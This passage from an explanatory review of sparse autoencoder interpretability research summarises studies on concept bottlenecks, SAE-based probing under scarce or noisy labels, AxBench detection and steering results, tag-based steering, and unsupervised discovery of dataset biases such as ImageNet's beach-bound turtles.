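On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full SAE, and its accuracy was within two points of the teacher's or higher. On the sixth, skin lesions, it still needed about half of the active features. On text, it sorted news articles by topic using about 94 concepts instead of 31,477, with the same 90.4% accuracy.

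Because the concepts are named last, a more careful procedure becomes affordable. A program can edit an image, for example by changing an object's colour, to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the result. AnyBottle kept an average of 145 concepts across the image datasets. For that many, the check with three people and 20 photographs would take about five hours and cost 58 dollars.

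The method selects features that help the small model match the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a misleading clue, the small model will too. It also needs class labels, and it can't find a concept that is missing from the SAE.

### Labelled text in place of labelled images

For language models, the labelled examples are texts instead of photographs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help when labels are scarce or poor. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy, and ran the texts through Gemma 2, an open language model from Google.

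For each task, they chose the SAE features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, typically 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the labels worse in three ways:

| Problem | Range tested | Average benefit from SAE features |
|---|---|---|
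| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training texts | None |
| Unbalanced labels | 5% to 95% "yes" | None |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | None |

For the first two problems, they picked the best classifier on separate validation texts, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without. This mimics adding SAEs to a practitioner's existing tools. For the problem with flipped labels, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression because the flipped labels would have made the validation texts unreliable.

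SAE features helped on some individual tasks but not on average. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a likely reason: an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so it loses information that a classifier could use.

The experiments also found features with misleading descriptions. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another had a plausible description, "mentions of living rooms", but its AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French text. Testing it only on English examples would not have revealed the problem.

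### Choosing features by name or by label

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods with and without concept labels on 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written names for SAE features. For each concept, they used 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, so their labels were known from the start, as with the objects in Hill and colleagues' rendered kitchens. Each text cost less than 0.006 cents, so the whole training set cost under 5 dollars.

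The methods had to detect the concept in new texts and steer the model, which means making it write about the concept while still following an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the steered texts from 0 to 2.

| Method | Use of concept labels | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Sets the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
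| SAE feature chosen by labels | Selects the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Sets the weights | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by name | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAE features chosen by name detected concepts less well than the difference of averages, but using labels to choose the features closed 90% of the gap. Many concepts therefore had a suitable feature other than the one named after them. Wu and colleagues agree that poor automatic names explain part of the SAE's weak result.

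The detection task was fairly easy, since counting words did almost as well as the better methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a method could also score higher by recognising the style of the model that wrote the text. The test included some misleading texts by GPT-4o-mini, which should limit this advantage.

Choosing the feature by labels did not improve steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got better results with different labels in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, matched each remaining tag to the features active mainly in its posts, and kept the 50 best pairs that also passed a test of the feature's effect on the model's output. Prompting the model worked better than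 these features, but on several forums they steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench.

The tags required no extra labelling because users had already added them for their own purposes, but they are incomplete. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe". Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tuned their matching score to favour features that respond to a post's main topic over those that respond to passing mentions.

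Their result shows that some well-labelled features are good for steering, but not that a user can find one for any given topic, since they kept only the best matches. The topics were also simpler than AxBench's, which probably explains why prompting improved too.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these disappointing results come from using SAEs for detection and steering, which both start with a concept the user has already chosen. They say SAEs are more useful for questions whose answer is a concept, such as "What makes people click on a headline?" A researcher may be familiar with the concept of surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

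ConceptScope reports that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles show them on beaches, and only 15% underwater. The class "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian settings, and "ice skating rink" with New York City. ImageNet has no labels for these settings, and an annotator with a fixed list of turtle parts would not have recorded the beach.

Finding concepts without labels is less useful to a user who asks about a particular concept. If no feature is named "bone spur", the network may not represent bone spurs, the SAE may have missed them, or the feature may have the wrong name. A filter like the one in ConceptScope, which removed 90% of the features, may also have discarded it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to collect x-rays with and without bone spurs and test both the features and the original activations on them.

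Surprising discoveries also need labels to confirm them. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature often responded to sentences that looked ungrammatical despite their "grammatical" label. Confirming the errors required new labels, so they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences again. The majority disagreed with the original label in 25% of cases. An ordinary classifier trained on the original labels also flagged many of the same sentences, so the SAE was not essential for finding the errors.
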